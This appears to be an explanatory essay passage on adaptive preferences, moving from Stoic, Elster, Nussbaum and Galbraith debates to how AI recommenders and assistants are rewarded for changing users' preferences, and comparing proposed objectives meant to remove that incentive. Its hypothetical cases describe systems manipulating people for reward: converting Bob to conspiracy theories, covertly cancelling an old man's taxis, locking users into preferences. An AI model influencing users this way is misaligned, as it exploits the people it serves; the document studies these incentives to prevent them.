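Suppose a runner loses a leg. If she still wants above all to win marathons on foot, the desire will hurt her in several ways, which Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, collects from the Stoics and the Epicureans, two schools of ancient Greek philosophy. She will be disappointed repeatedly and worry about something she cannot control. The desire is itself unpleasant, like an itch. It also takes time and effort away from things she could achieve. If she comes to want to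 win wheelchair races instead, most of this stops.

In what Breakey calls *Hellenistic adaptation*, a person drops a desire because keeping it makes them unhappy. Someone who enters a wheelchair race as a second best hasn't adapted in this sense, because they still have the old desire. The change doesn't have to be very deliberate. Someone might just tell himself to get over a former lover.

The runner can follow this advice and still train as hard as ever. Breakey answers the worry that it leads to small lives by arguing that the Stoics could still attempt difficult things, because they took satisfaction in acting well, whatever the result.

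Donald Bruckner defended adaptive preferences in 2009, arguing that such a preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it, however they acquired it. Since most people want to be happy, Breakey expects them to endorse most of the desires they have adapted to become happier.

The Stoics also recommended adaptation for the sake of freedom. Epictetus warned that anyone who can give or withhold what you want is your master, so a Stoic becomes easier to please by needing less from others. This reasoning counts against some desires that are very easy to satisfy. A man who has come to want what only his feed supplies may get it every evening, but he depends on a company that can change the feed or start charging for it, and that may profit when its users need more from it.

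### The fox and the factory town

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, uses the fable to criticize utilitarians who judge policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. On their view, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't reach them, so his preferences are a poor justification for keeping them from him.

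Elster objects to desires changing without the person's awareness, but not to *character planning*, in which people knowingly reshape their desires as the Stoics did.

He also considers a change in the other direction, the Industrial Revolution, which may have made people want more than it gave them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that villagers score their life at 10 and, by their current wants, would score life in a factory town at 6. After they move to the town, their wants grow, and they score the town at 8, their old village at 4 and a richer town at 12. They would not go back, yet they are less satisfied than they were in the village. Judged by total satisfaction, they should have stayed, and a system that maximised real-time reward would have kept them there.

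Elster rejects that conclusion. The villagers had fitted their wants to a narrow life, and he holds that escaping such a life can be worth some frustration, because a large gain in autonomy can sometimes outweigh a small loss of welfare. If he is right, making people harder to please is sometimes good for them.

### Accepting too little

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum raise a related objection on behalf of people in severe deprivation. Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (2001) argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She and Sen look instead at *capabilities*, which her *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* explains as what people are actually able to do and to be.

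One of Nussbaum's examples is Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. According to Nussbaum, Vasanti found the abuse painful and bad but thought women had to put up with it. She did not see it as a violation of her rights. She later left and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police.

Breakey objects that Vasanti never came to prefer the abuse. She hated it but resigned herself to it, so a theory that counts frustrated desires can already explain why her life was going badly. This seems right about Vasanti, but it offers little help to a system that learns what people want from their behaviour, because someone who has given up complaining can behave just like someone who is satisfied.

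Nussbaum also describes women who had put up with poor conditions until a consciousness-raising programme made them much more discontented. They then demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. They had become harder to please, and few people would call that a loss. Perhaps they had always preferred clean water and had only just learned that they could get it, in which case the programme gave them information without changing their basic desires.

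Breakey treats adaptive preferences as good reasons for deciding what happens to the person who has them, but accepts that they are poor reasons for deciding what opportunities other people should get. A woman who has no chance of a career may sensibly stop wanting one. But if she concluded that her daughters should not have one either, she would be making the mistake of the fox who called the grapes sour because he couldn't reach them.

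### Four tests for one old man

To compare the tests, suppose the old man can no longer climb the stairs to the opera house, which has no lift. A year later he loves jazz and hardly misses opera. This could have happened in three ways:

- He was tired of missing the opera, so he set himself to learn about jazz.
- He drifted towards jazz without thinking about it, and now believes that opera was always overblown.
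- The robot taught him to like jazz without explaining why. It would have done so even if he could still reach the opera, because jazz is easier to supply.

In the table, a "yes" counts against the new taste.

| Question | He taught himself | He drifted | The robot taught him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he unaware of what was changing him? (Elster) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did losing the opera cause the change? (Elster) | Yes | Yes | No |
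| Was the obstacle unjust? (Sen and Nussbaum) | Yes, if the opera house could fit a lift | The same | The same |
| Would he reject the new taste on reflection? (Bruckner) | No | Probably not | Probably not |

The loss of an option is a poor test by itself, since the man who taught himself fails it and the robot passes. Elster therefore needs the question about awareness too, but that question is too strict. Colburn (2011) points out in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* that most preferences form unconsciously, including the desire for food when we are hungry.

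Colburn suggests looking for *covert* influence instead. An influence is covert if it can explain a person's preference only while they don't know about it. For example, the fox could not keep believing that the grapes are sour if he knew he believed it only because they were out of reach. By this standard, the drifting man's low opinion of opera is suspect, but his love of jazz may not be.

Whether the man is treated justly depends more on the opera house than on his taste. If the house could easily fit a lift and refuses, it wrongs him in all three versions, however much he enjoys his records. This gives the house a reason to fit the lift without giving anyone a reason to take away his records.

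Bruckner's test is the most lenient, and it fails when the change has also altered the standards people use when they reflect. Colburn discusses a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman's upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be rid of such disobedient preferences. If she examined her desires, she might well wrongly reject the desire not to wash the dishes instead of the desire to obey. Bob would pass the test too, since once he is a conspiracy theorist he would presumably endorse being one.

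In *Sour Grapes and Character Planning*, Bovens (1992) proposes that character planning leaves people with coherent preferences and sour grapes does not. In a case of sour grapes, the old man might dismiss an opera for its melodrama while loving the same melodrama in films. Like Heathwood's test for inauthentic desires, Bovens's test would detect a partial change in preferences but miss a thorough one.

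### Wants that producers create

Economists have argued about the same problem on the scale of a whole economy. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) disputes the idea that a rich country should produce more goods because people want them. Producers create many of those wants through advertising, and consumers pick up others from their neighbours, so production "only fills a void that it has itself created". Galbraith compares someone who praises production for satisfying these wants to an onlooker who applauds a squirrel for keeping up with the wheel the squirrel is turning.

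Galbraith accepts that a want can be worth satisfying even if its origin isn't respectable. In his example, if demons gave a man a passion for silk shirts every morning, it would make sense to find him some shirts. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and each new shirt stirred them up further, he might do better to get rid of some demons than to keep getting shirts.

Suppose a firm creates in people a desire of strength 5 for a gadget and then sells them the gadget. A theory that adds up satisfied desires counts this as a gain of 5, while Galbraith counts it as no gain. Fehige's view, that a satisfied desire is no better than no desire, gives the same result as Galbraith's here, but it applies to every desire, while Galbraith's claim covers only wants that people would not have had without the producers' efforts.

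The economist Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961) that this still covers far too much. He argues that apart from food, shelter and sex, we learn almost all our wants from other people. People would not want novels if nobody had written any, yet literature is not worthless. Schools try to give children a taste for it, and even employ writers to do so. Galbraith's premise is therefore true, but it does not follow that learned wants are unimportant.

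Hayek's reply succeeds against the claim that a want matters only if it arises spontaneously. But he concedes that Galbraith would have a point if producers could deliberately determine what consumers want. He denies that they can, because each producer competes with many others and consumers learn more from one another than from any seller.

A social media feed weakens both of these safeguards. The company that runs it chooses which sellers and which fellow consumers a user sees. It can also watch how he responds and adjust its choices, which a poster cannot do. A feed is therefore closer to Hayek's exception than ordinary advertising is. Still, researchers have measured only small changes on real platforms, and people have friends, books and rival apps, so no feed comes close to determining what its users want.

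### What the numbers leave out

None of these tests can be calculated from rewards and transitions alone, because these are the same in the case where a personal trainer nudges tired Diana and the case where a system converts Bob. Carroll and colleagues imagine a single system that is placed at random in one of the two cases. If it should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, it will get one of the cases wrong, whatever formula it uses to combine the rewards.

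One objection is that the model is incomplete, and that designers could add facts such as Diana installing the trainer because she wanted to exercise more, or Bob's new beliefs being false. Carroll and colleagues answer that designers will find it very hard to represent everything that matters and to elicit it from people. They think a system could plausibly learn nearly the same rewards in two cases that people judge in opposite ways.

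Even with a complete record, the designers would have to decide how much Diana's earlier request should count against her present wish for peace. The answer may also depend on her circumstances. If she is tired because she is ill, the trainer should probably let her rest, even if she gives every action the same score as before.

### When someone else chooses the change

In both cases an outside party chooses the change and may profit from it. That does not by itself justify denying the person what they have come to enjoy. Breakey describes Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. As an adult she is free of them and loves the game. Forbidding her to play would harm her, even though her parents exploited her, and her enjoyment now does not excuse what they did.

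In many disagreements about adaptive preferences, people treat these two judgements as one. Amy's endorsement is a good reason to let her play, but it does not show that her parents were entitled to produce the preference. Likewise, someone could respect Bob's choices as a conspiracy theorist and still think the system should never have converted him.

Colburn's idea of covert influence helps with the judgement about the outside party, because it lets us ask whether the method would have worked if it had been used openly. In one example that Colburn takes from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and people leave wanting ice cream without knowing why. In another, an advertisement links a cosmetic to an unconscious longing for adventure. If the advertiser stated the link openly, customers would laugh at it.

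Diana's trainer could tell her that exercise will probably make her want to exercise more, and it would still work. The robot could announce its plan to teach the old man about jazz, and he might still come to love it. If Bob's system told him that it was showing him conspiracy theories because believers bring in more reward, he would probably not come to believe them. Colburn also allows that a person may knowingly ask someone else to change their preferences by hidden means. The person's decision is then not covert, even though the method is.

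A change can be good for a person even if someone else profits from it, as piano teachers profit from lessons and novelists from a taste for novels. But the profit weakens one reason for trusting the change. If a friend recommends jazz to the old man, she has presumably thought about what would suit him, so her choice is some evidence that jazz will. Suppose the robot could teach him to love either jazz, which would raise his nightly score to 9, or chess, which would raise it to 8 and also bring him friends who would one day visit him in hospital. If the robot is rewarded only by this year's scores, it picks jazz. Its choice is evidence about his scores, and tells us about his wider interests only so far as the scores reflect them.

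A party that profits from a change may also control the alternatives. Galbraith imagines a town doctor who knocks pedestrians over with his car to keep the hospital full. His patients do need their beds. In the cooking game, the robot blocked the plates until the woman learned to like delivering onions. Since she could not reach the plates, she did well to like this task, and a Stoic would have advised it. If the old man's robot had secretly cancelled his taxis to the opera so that he would settle for jazz, he would be wise to enjoy the jazz, but the robot would still have wronged him.

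## Ways to remove the incentive and what they cost

If the old man's robot cancels his taxis, it does so because its reward includes his scores after he has settled for jazz. Designers could count fewer of his future scores, take the scores from a different preference state, or restrict what the robot may do to raise them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including real-time reward itself, on small cases such as Bob's and Diana's. They find that each objective either still leads to influence that people would object to or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

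### Looking only one step ahead

A system that optimizes only one step ahead has no incentive to accept a loss now for a gain later, so it does not influence Bob while he dislikes conspiracy theories.

A system with a short horizon still has an incentive to influence people when the reward is immediate, as with clickbait. A short horizon also doesn't help people who have already changed. If a friend has turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, the system gets a reward of 100 for showing him more conspiracy content and −100 for stopping, so it keeps him as he is.

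A one-step system also has no incentive to avoid harm that arrives later. Charlie always drinks one unit of water less than he aims to. If the system frightens him about dehydration, he starts to drink more and worry more, but only at the next step. A one-step system is therefore indifferent between frightening him and leaving him alone.

A system that looks only one step ahead cannot plan for the person's benefit either. A language tutor built this way would never set a dull grammar exercise to make the next month's reading easier. Experiments by Krueger and colleagues also showed that some training methods produce systems that act for the sake of later steps even when the reward covers only one step.

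### Serving the preferences someone started with

A designer could instead keep the long horizon but score every step by the person's initial preference state, θ_0:

U_IR = Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} R_{θ_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

The system now gains nothing from Bob's later enthusiasm. If he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, it never shows him any.

A system that serves people's initial preferences will also resist changes it didn't cause. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and later stops being one by chance, the system gets more reward by converting him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. In their cooking game, a robot that served the woman's initial liking for plates would try to stop her from delivering even one onion, since that might give her a taste for more. Remeasuring people's preferences periodically may not help, because someone the system has kept in one state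 may report the preferences of that state.

Serving a person's initial preferences can change those preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and score each step of it at −10.

Suppose we invent the other scores. While Derek is ambitious, he gives a step 5 if it makes or keeps him a poet and 0 otherwise. Once disillusioned, he gives any step without poetry 0. Over four steps, constant encouragement scores 20 by his initial preferences and doing nothing scores 0, so the system encourages him at every step. By the preferences he has at each step, he gets 5 at the first and −10 at each of the other three, for a total of −25.

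The system would keep Derek working as a poet even if he scored that life at −1,000 a step, because the objective counts only what he used to want. Carroll and colleagues judge this outcome undesirable. Someone who thinks a person can still have reason to pursue an ambition after losing enthusiasm for it might be less sure, though even they would probably let Derek stop.

A milder version makes a new plan at every step and scores it by the person's preferences at that step. It would still talk Derek into poetry, but it would let him give it up once he was disillusioned. If his ambition returned, it would talk him into poetry again.

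### Serving the preferences someone would have had

Lock-in arises because initial preferences go out of date. Another objective therefore uses the preferences that the person would probably have developed without the system:

U_NS = Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

At each step, this method averages the scores under all possible preference states, weighting each by how likely it would be under the inaction policy, π_noop. Suppose a twelve-year-old boy who loves prank videos would have an 80% chance of preferring football by fifteen if he didn't use his video app. A prank video scores 10 with a boy who likes pranks and 0 with one who likes football, and a football clip scores the reverse. When the boy is fifteen, the app receives 2 for a prank video and 8 for a football clip even if it has kept him hooked on pranks, so it gains nothing by doing so.

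But the formula does not account for which state the boy is in. If he is one of the 20% who would have kept loving pranks, the app still earns more by showing him football. A designer could reduce this problem by updating the forecast as the boy grows up, but an updated forecast may treat changes the app caused as his starting point.

This objective doesn't help Derek. Without the assistant he would have remained an ambitious man who wrote no poetry, so the forecast matches his initial preferences and the system drives him into the same unhappy life. The objective also doesn't reward improving on what would have happened anyway. If a gambler's craving would have deepened without the system, the system has to serve the deeper craving.

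### Ruling out influence altogether

A stricter approach keeps real-time reward but allows only policies under which preferences develop exactly as they would under inaction. In symbols, the system maximises U_RT subject to

P(ξ | π) = P(ξ | π_noop),

where ξ is the sequence of preference states. By construction, the objective creates no influence incentive as Carroll and colleagues define it. It protects both Bob and Derek, because converting either of them would break the constraint.

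The constraint also forbids Diana's trainer to nudge her and a teacher to give pupils a taste for novels. Almost anything an assistant does might shift someone's preferences a little, and the constraint makes no exception for small or welcome shifts. But it would allow the system that swapped football for opera and opera for football, because the probability of each stayed the same, even though the system reversed the outcome in every case.

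### Acting only where every preference state agrees

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that permits some influence. For each preference state θ, let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when θ scores every step. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ.

The system must choose a *Pareto efficient* policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one state's scores and at least as good by every other state's.

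They illustrate the rule with Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and whom the system can encourage toward either career. Taylor would rank cooking first as a cook and teaching first as a teacher, but would rank being stuck last in every state. The rule therefore permits the system to encourage either career but doesn't determine which.

This rule compares policies only within a single preference state, which removes a difficulty that real-time reward never solved. Dividing all of Bob's scores as a conspiracy theorist by ten doesn't change the result, and neither does adding 20 to every score in one state. In the earlier example where inaction was preferred in both states, real-time reward favoured influence, but this rule forbids it.

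The drawback is that any reachable state can block an action, even a state the system would never bring about. Suppose a tutor could teach so badly that a pupil came to score every hour of algebra at −100. That possible pupil would reject the whole algebra course, so the tutor would not be allowed to teach it. Pettigrew has suggested a less demanding test for nudges, which is that the person should approve both before and after. Under this test, the pupil who never comes to exist would not count, but the trainer still could not nudge Diana, who objects beforehand.

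The rule has the opposite weakness in Charlie's case. He scores drinking two units of water above drinking one whether he aims for two or three, so the rule allows the system to frighten him into drinking two. He ends up less satisfied, but the rule doesn't count this loss because it never compares his score when calm with his score when anxious, though leaving out such comparisons is what protects Bob.

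### The objectives side by side

One of the two remaining objectives scores everything by the person's final preferences, on the theory that people judge best in hindsight. It does the least to stop the system from changing those preferences. Even at H = 1, converting Bob scores 100, because his new preferences determine the score, while leaving him alone scores 10. Training a chatbot on ratings that people give at the end of a conversation resembles this objective.

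The other approach treats one preference state as correct, such as the one a person would be in if calm and fully informed. This works if the designers choose the state well, but the original problem was how to choose it. The approach can also go wrong as Derek's case did, by moving people away from the state whose preferences it serves.

The table shows what each objective leads to, according to Carroll and colleagues, for people who start in their original state. When several policies are equally good, they list the one that seems worst.

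| Objective | Bob | Derek | News or clickbait | Diana | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Converts him: bad | Leaves him alone: good | News until the last step: good | Nudges her: unclear | Leaves him alone: fairly good |
| Final preferences | Converts him: bad | Encourages him: bad | News: good | Nudges her: unclear | Leaves him alone: fairly good |
| Initial preferences | Leaves him alone: good | Encourages him: bad | Clickbait: bad | Leaves her alone: fairly good | Worries him: unclear |
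| Preferences without the system | Leaves him alone: good | Encourages him: bad | Clickbait: bad | Leaves her alone: fairly good | Worries him: unclear |
| One step ahead | Leaves him alone: good | Encourages him: bad | Clickbait: bad | Leaves her alone: fairly good | Worries him badly: bad |
| No influence allowed | Leaves him alone: good | Leaves him alone: good | News: good | Leaves her alone: fairly good | Leaves him alone: fairly good |
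| Every state agrees | Leaves him alone: good | Leaves him alone: good | News: good | Leaves her alone: fairly good | Worries him: unclear |

Only the last two rows contain no bad verdict. But serving news counts as inaction in the clickbait case, so the rule against influence leads to inaction in all five cases, and the agreement rule leads to action only in Charlie's. The choice of cases favours caution, since four of the five involve influence that at least one of the person's selves has good reason to resent. If all five were about a child learning to read, the cautious rules would look much worse. Carroll and colleagues stress that the verdicts are their judgements and that readers may disagree.

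### Cutting the route through preferences

Another approach lets preferences change but stops the system from earning anything by changing them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, applies it to what they call *delicate* parts of the world. These are things for which it is hard to write down a good reward and which are easy to damage on purpose, such as a user's preferences or political beliefs. The method has four steps:

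1. The designers decide which variables are delicate and draw a causal diagram of how actions affect reward.
2. They choose a default action and forecast how the delicate variables would develop after it.
3. For each action the system might take, they calculate the total reward as if the delicate variables followed that forecast, while everything else responds to the action.
4. The system takes the action with the highest total, and the calculation starts again at the next step.

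In the earlier example, a site first shows either an election article or a cat video, then shows another election article. Users are more likely to click on the later article if they have read the first. Suppose the default is the cat video.

| First item | Ordinary total | Total with the interests the video would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Election article | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Cat video | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |

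The site shows the article under the ordinary objective and the video, which the user likes better, under the path-specific one. If the article were the default, the totals would be 1.1 for the article and 1.3 for the video, so the site would still choose the video. The path-specific calculation has no path of arrows from the decision through the user's interests to the reward, so by the theorem of Everitt and colleagues there can be no control incentive on those interests.

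The system can still respond when preferences change for other reasons. The paper illustrates this with an agent fetching an ice cream. A long path gives a reward of 1, because the ice cream melts on the way. A short path would give 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person stayed put, so it takes the long path. But if the person has already fallen in by accident, it takes the short path.

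That is convenient if someone's taste in music has changed, but less comforting in Bob's case. The simplest forecast holds the delicate variables at their present values, which amounts to the milder version of initial-preference scoring. A recommender built this way would not convert Bob, but if a friend converted him, it would keep recommending conspiracy theories to him. Similarly, the agent by the river has no incentive to pull the person out.

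### Why users drifted anyway

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' toy news recommender, which has ten types of user and ten types of article. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not users' loyalty to the service, because they thought a recommender may fairly earn loyalty by being good. They changed the scores that population-based training used to select recommenders, so that a recommender no longer got credit for changing its users' interests.

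They tried three forecasts of those interests: that they would stay as they began, that they would develop as under random recommendations, and that each user's preference for their favourite topic would grow slightly at every step. All three reduced the drift in interests over 2,000 steps, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. The forecast based on random recommendations worked slightly better than the other two. Context swapping, which Krueger and colleagues had tried, reduced drift at first but eventually increased it because it made the recommenders more accurate.

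The drift continued because users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same topics. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* therefore adds *stability* as a condition for safety, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to be bad. The paper compares a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but survives being used as a hammer. Political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already face pressure from many directions. But if the content that interests someone most also radicalises them, a recommender with no incentive to radicalise anyone will still do so. Stability is hard to prove, and a single bad side effect disproves it. The method thus works well against a recommender that tampers with users for gain, but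 poorly when the recommender changes them by pleasing them.

### Estimating what someone would have wanted

Most of these remedies require predicting how a person would have developed without the system, or under some default. Nobody can observe that development in someone who uses the system.

Carroll and colleagues sketch a method in which developers would group people by preference state, learn a reward function for each group, and use records of past interactions to estimate how people move between states. This method needs much the same assumptions as equating clicks with real-time reward, including that developers can tell which state each person is in. In their 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues relaxed that assumption by inferring users' states from their choices.

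A platform could also withhold its recommender from a random group of users for several months. Suppose 30% of that group lose interest in prank videos, compared with 10% of the users who keep the recommender. If the recommender never makes anyone lose interest, about 20% of the users who keep it are still interested only because of it. The platform wouldn't know which users these are. The experiment may also measure the wrong alternative, since people without one recommender are likely to spend the time with another company's.

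Path-specific objectives are even harder to apply. To score the election article, the site needs to know how a user would behave after seeing it if his interests had developed as though he had seen the cat video. No user is ever in that position. The paper acknowledges that, beyond a single time step, experiments can't identify these effects without further assumptions, though a simulation can calculate them. It suggests that approximations are still useful, because even an inaccurate forecast removes the incentive as long as the forecast doesn't depend on what the system does. But an inaccurate forecast may lead the system to serve preferences that the person neither has nor would have had.

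A recommender can do nothing in more than one way, so better data would not settle what "without the system" should mean. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison depends on the setting, and that for an educational system it might be a human tutor. They also point out that no intervention is a poor baseline when someone's current path involves addiction or violence.

### Limits on influence instead of a ban

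In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran start from the view that people build their preferences through interaction, so that every design influences them and neutrality is not an option. They consider the agreement rule too conservative, because inaction always passes its first test and would probably often win. Their alternative is to maximise an estimate of the person's well-being under five constraints:

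- The system should not create too much conflict between the person's momentary wants, goals, commitments and values.
- At the end, the person should not strongly wish that things had gone differently.
- The system should not move the person's preferences too far from a baseline.
- It should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape those preferences.
- The less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it should keep the person's options open.

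Bob's case shows why one constraint would not be enough. He is a contented conspiracy theorist, so his case would satisfy the second constraint, which relies on his final preferences, but it would violate the fourth if the theories are false. The old man's love of jazz involves no false belief, so his case would depend mainly on the limit on influence.

That limit applies to Δ_t, the distance at each step t between the average preference state under the system's policy and the average under the baseline policy. The sum of all the Δ_t must not exceed a budget B, and no single Δ_t may exceed a maximum, δ_max. Suppose θ, the strength of a user's interest in politics, stays at 0.2 under the baseline but rises to 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 under a recommender. The distances are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, which together use 0.30 of the budget. A lasting change uses more of the budget than a brief one because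 it counts again at every step.

The formula has two gaps. δ_max limits only the distance from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran intend it to limit the speed of change. With δ_max at 0.2, the formula allows a sudden jump of 0.2 but rules out a drift of 0.25 over several years. Comparing averages can also hide polarisation. If a system is equally likely to move a moderate user to −0.8 or to 0.8 on a political scale, the average stays at 0 and the measured influence is zero. Measuring the change from one step to the next would close the first gap, and comparing whole distributions would close the second.

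Kanwal and Tran call their proposal a sketch and report no experiments. They don't specify how to measure distance, which baseline to use or how large the budget should be, and a developer would need all three to apply it. In July 2026, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* still described personalised assistants as aiming at whatever the user currently seems to prefer.

Kanwal and Tran want stricter standards for systems that influence their users more and for longer. A simple model of what the user wants could be enough for a tool with a slight and passing influence, but a system that stays with a person for years and adapts to them would need much stronger guarantees. The old man's robot, which sees him every day and chooses his music, belongs in the second group.
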